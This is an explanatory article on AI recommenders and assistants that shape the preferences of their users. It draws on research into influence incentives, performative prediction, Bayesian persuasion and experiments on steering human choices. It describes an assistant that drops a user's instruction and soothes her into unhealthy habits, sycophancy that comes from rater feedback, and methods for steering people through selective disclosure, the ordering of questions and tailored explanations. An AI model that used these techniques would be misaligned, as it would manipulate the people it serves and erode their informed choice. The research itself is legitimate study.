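# AI advisers that shape the preferences of the people they advise

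## What does it mean for an AI adviser to shape what a person wants?

An AI adviser is a program that recommends things to people or answers their questions. Some advisers are recommender systems, which select and order the videos, posts or products that each user sees. Others are assistants, which are chat programs built on a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what words come next. Developers adjust both kinds according to how people respond, for instance what they click or which of two answers they prefer. This is a problem because what a program shows or says to someone can change what that person likes, and so change the responses that its developers count as success. Research on the problem draws on machine learning, moral philosophy and the psychology of how people form preferences.

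*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates most of the difficulty with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

It is already unclear which Alice the assistant should obey, and the assistant's training makes the problem worse. The developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, drops her original instruction and routinely goes along with unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might have found the outcome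 horrifying.

This thought experiment shows what one would have to look for, but it is not evidence that any assistant has done such a thing to anyone.

### Beliefs, preferences, choices and options

A preference here is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, as distinct from her beliefs about them and the choice she makes. An adviser can influence any of these, as well as which options are available to her.

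Everyday life has examples of each. A shopper reads on a nutrition label that her usual yoghurt is full of sugar. Her belief changes, and she buys another brand because she already wanted less sugar. A man whose friend takes him to jazz concerts for a year comes to like jazz better than the music he grew up with, so his preference has changed. When a cafeteria manager moves the fruit to eye level, diners take more of it. Their choices have changed, though their beliefs and preferences may be the same as the day before. If the manager stops selling fizzy drinks, the diners' options change.

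Alice first instructed the assistant to take away one of her options. The soothing instead acts on her preferences, and possibly on her beliefs too. Ordering fries is a choice, which could have several causes. She may have come to think that fries are harmless, stopped caring about the harm, been tempted by a picture of fries, or found nothing else open. A record of her clicks and orders would look the same in all of these cases. This matters for the evidence because companies mostly log choices.

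"Preference" also covers several things. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's idea of who she is, and abstract values. Alice can want a burger and also want to be someone who doesn't eat burgers. If she eats one some evening, her longer-term commitment may still be intact. The assistant in the story changes the commitment itself, since by the end she no longer minds eating burgers.

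Influence means a difference from what would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues measure it against a no-action baseline, which is how the person's standards would have developed if the system had done nothing. Alice, for example, might have gone back to fast food without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran describe a well-documented pattern in which people plan to wait for the better option while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the moment approaches. If Alice was going to do that anyway, the assistant influenced her only by whatever it added. In practice, nobody can observe what Alice would have done without the assistant, and it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean for a program she has just asked a question. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is hard to pin down in real settings and use it mainly as a theoretical tool.

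Influence is not bad in itself. People use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots because they want to change. An assistant that kept Alice on her diet for a year would also influence her.

### Influence without threats or lies

The familiar words for bad influence fit Alice's case poorly. It helps to have definitions.

In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces from Aquinas into the twentieth century, coercion is the use or threat of force to make people do things. This excludes disapproval and wheedling. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define coercion somewhat more broadly, as constraining someone's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer intends. They define rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons that she can think about and evaluate.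 They add that coercion and rational persuasion are both forthright, since a person usually knows when someone is threatening her or arguing with her.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying.

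A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change to the setting in which people choose, meant to change what they choose. Putting fruit at eye level is the standard example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, meant changes that help people choose better. Manipulation is the hardest of the five to define. The working definition here is influence that gets around or exploits a person's reasoning, but philosophers dispute the exact terms, and *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) still describes manipulation as not well understood. One fairly clear difference from coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and distorts how she reaches decisions or forms preferences.

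Suppose the assistant tells Alice that one burger won't undo a month of good dinners, that constant worry is unpleasant, and that lots of people relax their diets now and then. All of this is true. Nobody has threatened her, and she can still order a salad, so this isn't coercion on either definition.

Whether the assistant deceives Alice depends on the details of the story. If the truths it selects leave her thinking that her diet doesn't affect her illness, she now has a false belief, and she got it much as John got his. Her preferences change without deception if she keeps an accurate view of the risks throughout and only comes to care less about them. This is possible, since people often talk themselves into caring less about risks they understand.

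The traditional definition of deception also requires intent. The developers in the story intended Alice to be satisfied and may never have thought about her diet, and whether a trained program intends anything at all is an open question. So even the version in which Alice ends up with a false belief might not count as deception. Some philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent, and it may be the safer word here. Manipulation, as Susser and colleagues define it, also requires intent. It means influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence on Alice is hidden in the sense that she doesn't know the reassurance reaches her because reassurance scored well in training, but perhaps no person set out to hide it.

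A rule against threats and false statements would therefore let the assistant's behaviour through.

### Why preferences can move at all

Kanwal and Tran summarise long-standing evidence from psychology that people often form a preference on the spot, when someone asks for it or when they have to choose. If people instead had a complete and settled ranking of everything, an adviser could inform them but could hardly change what they want.

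The best-known finding concerns framing. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon gives its survival rate as 90% than when the surgeon gives its fatality rate as 10%, although the two figures are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran cite this kind of result, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, as a classic of behavioural economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation presents the surgical example more cautiously, with the words "some evidence suggests". Framing effects are good evidence that wording can change a choice but much weaker evidence of lasting change, since a patient who agreed to an operation after hearing "90% survival" may not have a new attitude to risk afterwards.

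Researchers have also found that people can express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between two things, rate them or put a price on them. This makes it hard to establish a person's "real" preference before the adviser influences it, because measuring the preference may itself affect the result.

The evidence that choosing changes later preferences is more directly relevant to Alice, and also more contested. In the standard experiment, called the free-choice paradigm, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, note that researchers had shown this repeatedly over fifty years. They also describe a serious flaw in the method,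 which the economist M. Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen had identified. First ratings are imprecise, so when someone gives two items the same score and then picks one, her choice suggests that she liked it slightly better from the start. Her second rating may only reflect that existing preference more accurately, in which case the gap between the items would widen even if choosing had changed nothing.

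Defenders of the effect can point to an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, described in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences among smells. The experiment used "blind" choices, in which participants believed they were choosing but were not. These choices couldn't reveal existing preferences, yet the participants' preferences still shifted afterwards. Risen and Chen had accepted this kind of design as a valid way to avoid the problem. So the effect is probably real, but older studies without such a control don't reliably show its size.

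Kanwal and Tran add that choosing changes preferences mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain. If that carries over from the laboratory, an adviser can most easily shape what a person wants when she hasn't made up her mind, such as which hobby to take up or what to think of an unfamiliar political question. Alice, who has an illness and an explicit resolution, would be harder to influence than most people. But it is far from certain that the finding carries over, because these experiments deal with minor choices over a short time, while a diet is a more serious and longer-term choice.

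### How people's responses train a system

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to a program's behaviour. Training adjusts the program's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The program need not enjoy the number or have any notion of it. When researchers say that a system "learned" to soothe Alice, they mean that soothing scored well, so training made it more frequent.

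For a recommender system, the score usually comes from engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time and similar behavior. If a video app shows a user ten videos and she clicks on only one, the simplest scheme counts the click as 1 and each ignored video as 0. After a great many such records, the program can estimate fairly well which videos a given user will click on, and it puts those at the top.

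Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and training favours those that lead to more reward. Carroll and colleagues describe these systems as maximising total reward over a period, so a video that brings little reward today can still score well if it leads to more clicks next week. If last month's videos changed a user's taste, her clicks this month reflect the new taste, and the scoring procedure counts them the same as her earlier clicks.

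The reward used to train an assistant comes from people's judgements. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a human rater says which is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will favour. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

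Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that he has been eating badly for a month and asks if it matters. One possible answer is kind and a bit vague, while another tells him plainly that it does matter, given his blood pressure. If seven out of ten raters prefer the kind answer, the reward model will score kind, vague answers above plain warnings, and the assistant will learn to give them, even though no developer decided that it should be vague about blood pressure.

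Carroll and colleagues stress that raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. An answer can win a comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out an inconvenient fact. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter or agree with users at the expense of good advice, as consistent with training on such judgments.

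In the usual procedure, the raters are annotators who compare answers on the developer's behalf, so the model learns a general habit of saying things that please raters. But the training of Alice's assistant counted her own later satisfaction toward its score, so changing Alice in particular could raise that score.

### What separates these systems from a human adviser

Human advisers shape preferences too. A doctor may have more information about Alice than any app has, a parent has had years to repeat the same advice, and a salesman's commission works much like a reward. Human advisers can have any of the features below, but it is unusual for one adviser to have them all.

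One difference between human and AI advisers is scale. A dietitian who is too lenient affects only her own patients, and another dietitian may be too strict, so their errors can offset each other across the population. When a single assistant serves millions of people, the same leniency reaches all of them, with no stricter adviser to offset it. Even a very small average effect could then matter for a population while being too small to notice in any one person.

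Susser and colleagues describe profiles of personal data that often hold thousands of data points about an individual, which an advertiser can use to work out when and how to approach her. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the report, the company could tell from teenagers' posts, pictures and activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers.

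 Susser and colleagues wrote before chat assistants were common. People now tell assistants directly that they are stressed or anxious, with no inference needed.

An AI adviser can also influence a person repeatedly, adjusting between one contact and the next. Susser and colleagues point out that a digital platform rearranges itself in real time using what it has gathered about the user, and keeps gathering data as she reacts. A billboard, by contrast, shows every driver the same picture. If Alice consults her assistant several times a day, a slight reassurance at breakfast can affect what she asks for at lunch, and her reaction at lunch can become data for their next exchange.

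None of this shows that such systems are better than people at changing minds. A detailed profile may be full of errors, and a firm that sells targeting has every reason to exaggerate its effects. Advertising gives some grounds for caution. Michael Phillips (1997), cited in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertisements over consumers. The same entry calls the popular picture of subliminal advertising almost certainly a wild exaggeration.

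## How can a system that predicts people steer them without lying or forcing?

An adviser that never lies or threatens can still steer people by choosing which true statements to make, which facts to hold back, and which questions and options to raise first. If it can predict how people will react, it can make the choices that bring it the best score. Economists and computer scientists have worked out the mathematics of this, mostly for idealised people. Experiments on real people use settings much simpler than advice.

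### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some predictions change the outcome they are about, which researchers call performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, making her more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers switch to the road that is predicted to be empty and fill it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank that predicts an applicant will default and so charges him a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for him to repay.

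Ordinary machine learning leaves this out. It treats the data as fixed and looks for the model with the smallest average error on them. The performative version lets the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once the developers deploy the model, and ℓ(θ; z) for the error, or loss, on a single data point z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

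PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], for z from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, developers can reduce this number in two ways. They can fit the model better to people as they are, or they can choose a model that changes people's behaviour so that it is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

Suppose a website publishes a forecast of what percentage of visitors will choose option X, and visitors tend to follow the crowd. If 20% choose X when the site announces 20%, and 90% choose X when it announces 90%, then both forecasts are true.

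Developers can score each forecast by counting a visitor as 1 if she chooses X and 0 if she doesn't, then squaring the difference between that number and the forecast. The expected error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 with the 20% forecast and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 with the 90% forecast. A nearly unanimous crowd is easier to predict than a divided one, so a system scored on accuracy does better by announcing 90%. The system steers visitors by choosing between two true forecasts, and nobody who compared the forecast with the outcome would find anything wrong.

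Which forecast the developers settle on depends on how they search. Say the site currently announces 20%, and they test the 90% forecast on their existing records, in which 20% of visitors chose X. The error is very high, at 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65. It falls to 0.09 only after the site publishes the new forecast and people respond. Developers who use only past records would therefore stay at 20%. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the 20% forecast is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces. They compare stable models to echo chambers, since the developers never see a reason in the data to change anything. To discover the 90% forecast, the developers would have to test forecasts on live users or model how users react.

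The example also depends on an unusually strong reaction. For both forecasts to be true, raising the announced figure by 70 points must raise the share of people who choose X by 70 points. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one true public forecast exists if people's response varies continuously with the announcement. But if each extra point in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than a point, only one forecast can be true, so the system can't steer people by choosing between true forecasts.

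Even then, rewarding a system for low error doesn't guarantee that its forecasts will be true if people react to them. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises the outcome by half a point, so that announcing 20% still makes 20% choose X, while announcing 0% makes 10% choose it. The 0% forecast is false, but its expected squared error is 0.10, lower than the true forecast's 0.16. An auditor could at least catch this case by comparing the 0% forecast with the 10% outcome.

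### Choosing what to reveal

Visitors who follow the crowd may be easy to steer. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that an adviser can also steer someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser is doing.

Suppose a financial adviser earns a fee each time a client accepts a plan. The client accepts only if she thinks the plan is at least 50% likely to suit her, and before hearing anything she puts the chance at 30%. The adviser can find out whether the plan suits her, and chooses a rule in advance for what to disclose. In a group of 100 such clients, the plan would suit 30.

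If the adviser discloses nothing, every client still sees a 30% chance that the plan suits her and refuses. If he discloses everything, the 30 clients whom the plan suits accept and the other 70 refuse. He can get more clients to accept by recommending the plan to all 30 whom it suits and to 30 of the other 70, picked at random. A client who knows this rule and receives a recommendation works out that the plan suits 30 of the 60 clients who received one. Her estimate is now exactly 50%, so she accepts. The 40 clients who get no recommendation know that the plan doesn't suit them and refuse, so 60% of clients accept, compared with 30% under full disclosure.

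No disclosure rule can get more than 60 clients to accept the plan. The plan suits only 30 people, and clients accept it only when they are at least 50% confident that it suits them. Their confidence is correct on average, so the plan must suit at least half of those who accept.

If "I recommend this" meant "this suits you", the adviser would be lying to half of the clients who accept. He can get the same result honestly by using a test that every suitable plan and three in seven unsuitable plans pass, such as a slightly vague questionnaire, and reporting each result accurately. The clients' beliefs are then correct given the evidence. A client who is barely willing to accept a plan with a 50% chance of suiting her must expect to gain as much from a suitable plan as she would lose from an unsuitable one. Across the 60 who accept, 30 gains cancel 30 losses, so the clients are on average no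 better off than if they had received no advice. Full disclosure would have given them the 30 gains without the losses.

The argument assumes that the adviser is committed to his rule. Once he meets a client, he would earn more by recommending the plan whatever the test said. If she suspects he does this, she learns nothing from his recommendation, her estimate returns to 30%, and she refuses. In some ways a program fits this assumption better than a person does, because its developers set its behaviour before any client arrives. But its users rarely know the rule, and the developers can change it without telling them. If users trust the recommendations more than the rule warrants, acceptance can rise above 60%. Those users then hold false beliefs, and the case starts to look like deception.

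Predicting people helps the adviser because his best rule depends on how confident a client must be to accept. He can get at most 50 acceptances per 100 clients if they need to be 60% sure, and 75 if they need to be only 40% sure. An adviser who could predict each client's threshold could tell her as little as that threshold allows. This would change her beliefs and her choice, but not what she wants from a financial plan.

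### Choosing the questions and their order

An assistant often replies to a request with a question. If a user asks for a restaurant, it may first ask whether she prefers meat or fish. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio argues that the most important choice is which questions to ask and in what order, and that this choice is made before she answers.

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) provides the theory behind the article. In its model, an assistant's operator earns a different amount from each item, and the user starts out knowing nothing about any of them. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user learns each group's average value to her, picks the best group, and moves on to the next question until only one item is left.

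A user choosing among three restaurants would rate the noodle bar 9, the trattoria 6 and the burger place 0, and the assistant's operator earns most from the trattoria. If the assistant asks, "Would you like the trattoria, or something else?", she compares 6 with the average of the other two, which is 4.5, and chooses the trattoria. If it had asked about the noodle bar first, she would have compared 9 with 3 and chosen the noodle bar. Both questions are honest. In the model, she also has no cause to regret choosing the trattoria, because she rates it higher than the average of the places she turned down.

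Banchio and colleagues prove that a user always ends up with an item at least as good for her as the average of all the items. Here the average is 5, so the operator can't lead her to the burger place with any sequence of questions. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the user is rather passive. She judges "something else" by its average and looks only one step ahead, whereas a real user could ask for the whole list.

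How much the operator gains depends on how well it knows the user. An operator that fully knows her tastes needs only one recommendation to lead her to the most profitable item she would accept. If it doesn't know her tastes, any fixed order of recommendations can do almost arbitrarily badly. Banchio's article compares this to a waiter who always begins with the most expensive dish and finds that some customers ignore him. The best policy in this case is to randomise the first recommendation, which guarantees more than 1/(n − 1) of what a fully informed operator would earn, where n is the number of items, or more than a tenth with eleven items. This is a worst-case figure, and an ordinary user may be much easier to steer, but the gap gives some idea of how much an operator could gain by predicting people.

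Having alternatives also protects the user. If she can leave for another service, and the operator doesn't know how good that service is, the operator's best policy is to give every item some chance of appearing and sometimes offer a longer list. If she has nowhere else to go and doesn't know what the assistant has left out, the operator's best policy is to show her only the item it prefers. Banchio and colleagues call their paper a theoretical exercise and note that the operator's aim could equally be safety or a balanced selection of news sources.

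### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move people. Choose a group of participants U, and some data about each of them, such as how many minutes a day they spend watching a certain kind of video. Let z(u) be the data for participant u as things stand, and z_f(u) what the data would be if the firm took action f, for instance by adopting a new ranking rule. Performative power is the average change under whichever available action changes people most:

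P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summing over every u in U

Because the formula uses distances, movements in opposite directions don't cancel. If the most disruptive ranking rule made half the viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, average viewing would stay the same, but the firm's performative power would be ten minutes. Performative power is the largest effect a firm could have, whether or not it acts, so the effect of any one action is a lower limit on it. An investigator can establish that limit without knowing what the firm is aiming at.

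Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power, meaning how much its actions can change people, limits how much it can gain from steering. If that power is small, fitting predictions to existing data is already close to the best the firm can do. In their simple market model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to individual users. It can fall to zero when two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, which agrees with Banchio and colleagues' result about users who can leave.

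Performative power measures change in recorded data, usually data about behaviour. Like the record of Alice's clicks and orders, it can't show whether anyone's preferences have changed. Later sections cover research findings from real platforms.

### Experiments with a model of the chooser

In all of this theory, the adviser knows how people will respond. Several research groups have tested whether a model fitted to data on human choices is good enough to steer real people.

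In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than qualitative principles from psychology. They called the model-based approach "choice engineering". Participants made 100 choices between two options and learned after each one whether they had earned a reward. Contestants submitted algorithms that determined when each option would give a reward, with the goal of drawing as many choices as possible to one of them. Each algorithm had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the organisers recruited 3,521 people online and paired each with a single algorithm.

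*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful method in the competition's task, and calls this a proof of concept. *Behind RaCaS*, by the designers of the RaCaS entry, also describes that entry as a winner. RaCaS relied on people's attraction to patterns: choosing the option the designers favoured produced rewards at regularly lengthening intervals, and choosing the other option suspended the pattern. Since both papers claim victory, the competition is better evidence that a designer can bias choices by timing rewards than that quantitative models are the best way to do it.

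Before those results appeared, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had used the same task in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* to measure how far a trained system could shift people's choices. They first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without interference. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this network towards a target option, rewarding the adversary each time the network picked that option. When the adversary assigned rewards to 157 new participants, the participants chose the target option 70% of the time, although both options carried the same number of rewards.

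The adversary's method resembles selective disclosure. It placed rewards on the target option when the participant was likely to choose it, and used up the other option's rewards when she was unlikely to see them. Every reward she saw was real, but her sample was badly unrepresentative. A good model of people in particular also seems to matter. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58% when tested on the simulated human, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

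In a second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's ordering, about a quarter more than the 9.5 they made when the same symbols appeared in random order. This adversary received no information about how the individual was responding.

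The third task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round a participant received 20 units and could give some to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the partner, played by the adversary, decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A different adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them. The first adversary's early generosity involved no false statement, but it came close to deception because it gave people a mistaken idea of what the partner would do later.

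These are large effects for such limited means, but the tasks were very different from advice. Someone choosing between two squares on a screen has no prior opinion about them, nobody else to consult, and only a cent at stake. The research on choice and preference in the previous section suggests that people are easiest to influence under these conditions. But real advisers can use language and repeated contact over months, which the adversary could not, so the experiments could also underestimate how much influence is possible. The experiments also recorded only choices made during the task, and none tested whether participants still liked the target option the next day.

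Experiments on explanations are closer to advice. Many decision aids recommend an option and highlight the facts that counted most towards it. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes a system that predicts how showing or emphasising an explanation would affect the user, and uses the prediction to guide her towards the decision the AI suggests.

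Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how far an AI's explanations alone can steer people's decisions. For each of four tasks, including predicting a stranger's income and whether a defendant would reoffend, they fitted models of human decisions to data from between 42 and 80 people. They then used the models to alter the explanations and push new participants towards chosen answers, without changing the AI's recommendations. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks when they tried to make people biased, for example against Black defendants, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the four when they tried to make people more accurate. In both cases participants found the altered explanations no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

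In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tailored an AI's explanations to each person. Their 167 participants first made decisions without help, which the researchers used to estimate what each person paid attention to. Participants then made 50 decisions with the AI's advice. The researchers never changed the AI's prediction, but they wrote explanations that blended the AI's actual criteria with the participant's own, in five proportions from 0% to 100%. Someone who judged income mainly by education might read that education was decisive, even if the AI had relied mostly on working hours.

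When predicting incomes, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once at least 75% of the blend came from their own criteria. The same happened when they predicted whether someone would want a second date, where agreement also rose at only 25%. Yang and colleagues add that matched explanations made participants more uniformly susceptible. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement didn't change significantly, but their trust in the AI and satisfaction with it rose. Agreement might not have changed because people are more careful when a decision seems serious. The effect on decisions could also come later, if people who trust the AI more check it less, but a single session of 50 decisions can't show whether that happens.

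In both studies the altered explanations misdescribed the AI's reasons, so they aren't clear examples of steering without falsehood. An honest version would show each person whichever of the AI's real reasons were most likely to convince her. Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment afterwards. For the high-stakes task, 71.8% objected to the adjustment and 95.2% said disclosure was necessary.

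## Why would training reward a system for changing its users?

A system that can steer people will learn to steer them only if this raises its score. The forecasting website raised its score by making its visitors easier to predict. Recommenders and assistants can raise their scores by showing people better things, or by changing people so that they click and approve more easily.

### A model of people whose standards change

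Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions the system can choose, transitions (the probability of each next state), and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays fixed, which suits chess, where checkmate is worth the same on move 60 as on move 10, but people change their minds about what things are worth.

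Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything about her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. (In the formula for performative risk, θ stood for a model's settings. Here it stands for a person's state of mind.) R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that she, in cognitive state θ, gives to the system taking action a in state s and bringing about state s′. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state and her next cognitive state together:

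T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A single action by Alice's assistant can change both her situation and the standards by which she judges it. Ordering a burger changes the state, because a burger is now on its way. Soothing her worries about burgers changes θ, which represents her standards.

In this model, θ can change even when a person's preferences, in the ordinary sense, do not. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate a second breakfast lower than the first, but few people would say that her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count becoming full or correcting a belief as a change in her reward function. They still allow θ to include such things, because existing methods for learning rewards from people's feedback can't reliably separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases. Their results therefore cover influence on all of these.

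The model also defines the no-action baseline precisely, as the probability of each course that a person's standards could take under a policy that always does nothing. Any policy that changes those probabilities influences her. A training objective has an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences her. If at least one best-scoring policy does not, the objective has no influence incentive, although training might still produce a system that influences her.

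### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can at each step either show a conspiracy theory to Bob, who dislikes them, or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob values a step of exposure at −100 and a step of inaction at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values them at 100 and −100.

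The system's score is the total of these values over H steps, where Bob's standards at the start of each step decide what that step is worth:

U = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summing over t = 0 to H − 1

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders using reinforcement learning maximise something very like this. For Bob, the totals come out as follows.

| Number of steps | Do nothing every time | Expose Bob every time |
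|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure loses 100 points and the second gains 100, so over two steps the system scores higher by leaving Bob alone. By the third step, exposing him gives the higher total, and the difference grows by 90 points with each further step. Over three or more steps, the only optimal policy is to expose Bob every time, so the objective has an influence incentive.

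This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If Bob dreads conspiracy theories so much that the first exposure loses him 1,000 points, exposing him gives a higher total score from the thirteenth step instead of the third. Bob could set the penalty high enough to outweigh any future gain, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the altered Bob could then raise his own numbers to secure the opposite result, and the two could keep doing this forever. They also note that adding up the scores assumes a point means the same to both Bobs, which is contested.

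A recommender that counts clicks has this assumption built in, because a click from either Bob adds 1. It also can't record anything like −100. An unwelcome video scores 0, the same as any other video he ignores. So if the first conspiracy theory horrifies Bob but he doesn't close the app, the system loses only one possible click.

An influence incentive is not always bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she values nudges at 100, even nudges given while she is tired. Training would again favour nudging her every time. Many people would welcome such a trainer, though some would find it paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so deciding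 which influence is acceptable requires a further judgement about whose standards should count.

### Longer and shorter horizons

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about long horizons. Suppose that a person has two possible sets of standards, and that a particular action permanently moves her from the first to the second. Suppose also that the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing her than it can by leaving her as she is. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes total reward changes her.

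Training rewards changing the user because the change reduces reward once but increases it at every step afterwards. If the change loses 500 points and then brings in 5 extra points per step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps. A larger initial loss only means that the horizon must be longer. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

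The theorem applies only if the changed person yields more reward than the unchanged one. If Bob would click as often on cookery videos as on conspiracy theories, converting him would not increase the system's reward. The theorem also concerns best-scoring policies, which training may never produce.

Shortening a system's horizon prevents influence in some cases but causes it in others. A system that looked only two steps ahead would not influence Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe a site that can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait, meaning items with exaggerated headlines. A system with a short horizon would choose clickbait because it gets more engagement today, even though the reader becomes disillusioned and engages less from then on.

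Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader is worth 8 points on a visit when she sees news and 10 when she sees clickbait, but that clickbait disillusions her, and a disillusioned reader is worth at most 3 points a visit. A system with a horizon of one visit shows clickbait. Over ten visits, opening with clickbait earns at most 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 points, while showing news every time earns 80. The longer horizon removes most of the incentive to show clickbait, but the best ten-visit policy still shows it on the last visit, when there is no later engagement to lose, for a total of 82. Clickbait in this example changes the reader's beliefs about the site, and perhaps not what she wants to read. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

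A short horizon also doesn't remove the incentive to influence people if they rate the system after it has acted on them. Suppose the system takes a single step with Bob and then asks him to rate it. He gives it 10 if it did nothing, but 100 if it showed him a conspiracy theory that changed his preferences. Training would then reward influence even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chat assistants to be similar, because raters compare answers after reading them.

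Horizons also limit which kinds of influence a system can learn. If training adds up reward over only five steps, the system can't learn a way of changing someone that takes twenty. This is the best argument for short horizons, but they equally prevent a system from learning slow kinds of influence that people want, such as teaching them a difficult subject. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence users.

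### Earlier versions of the argument

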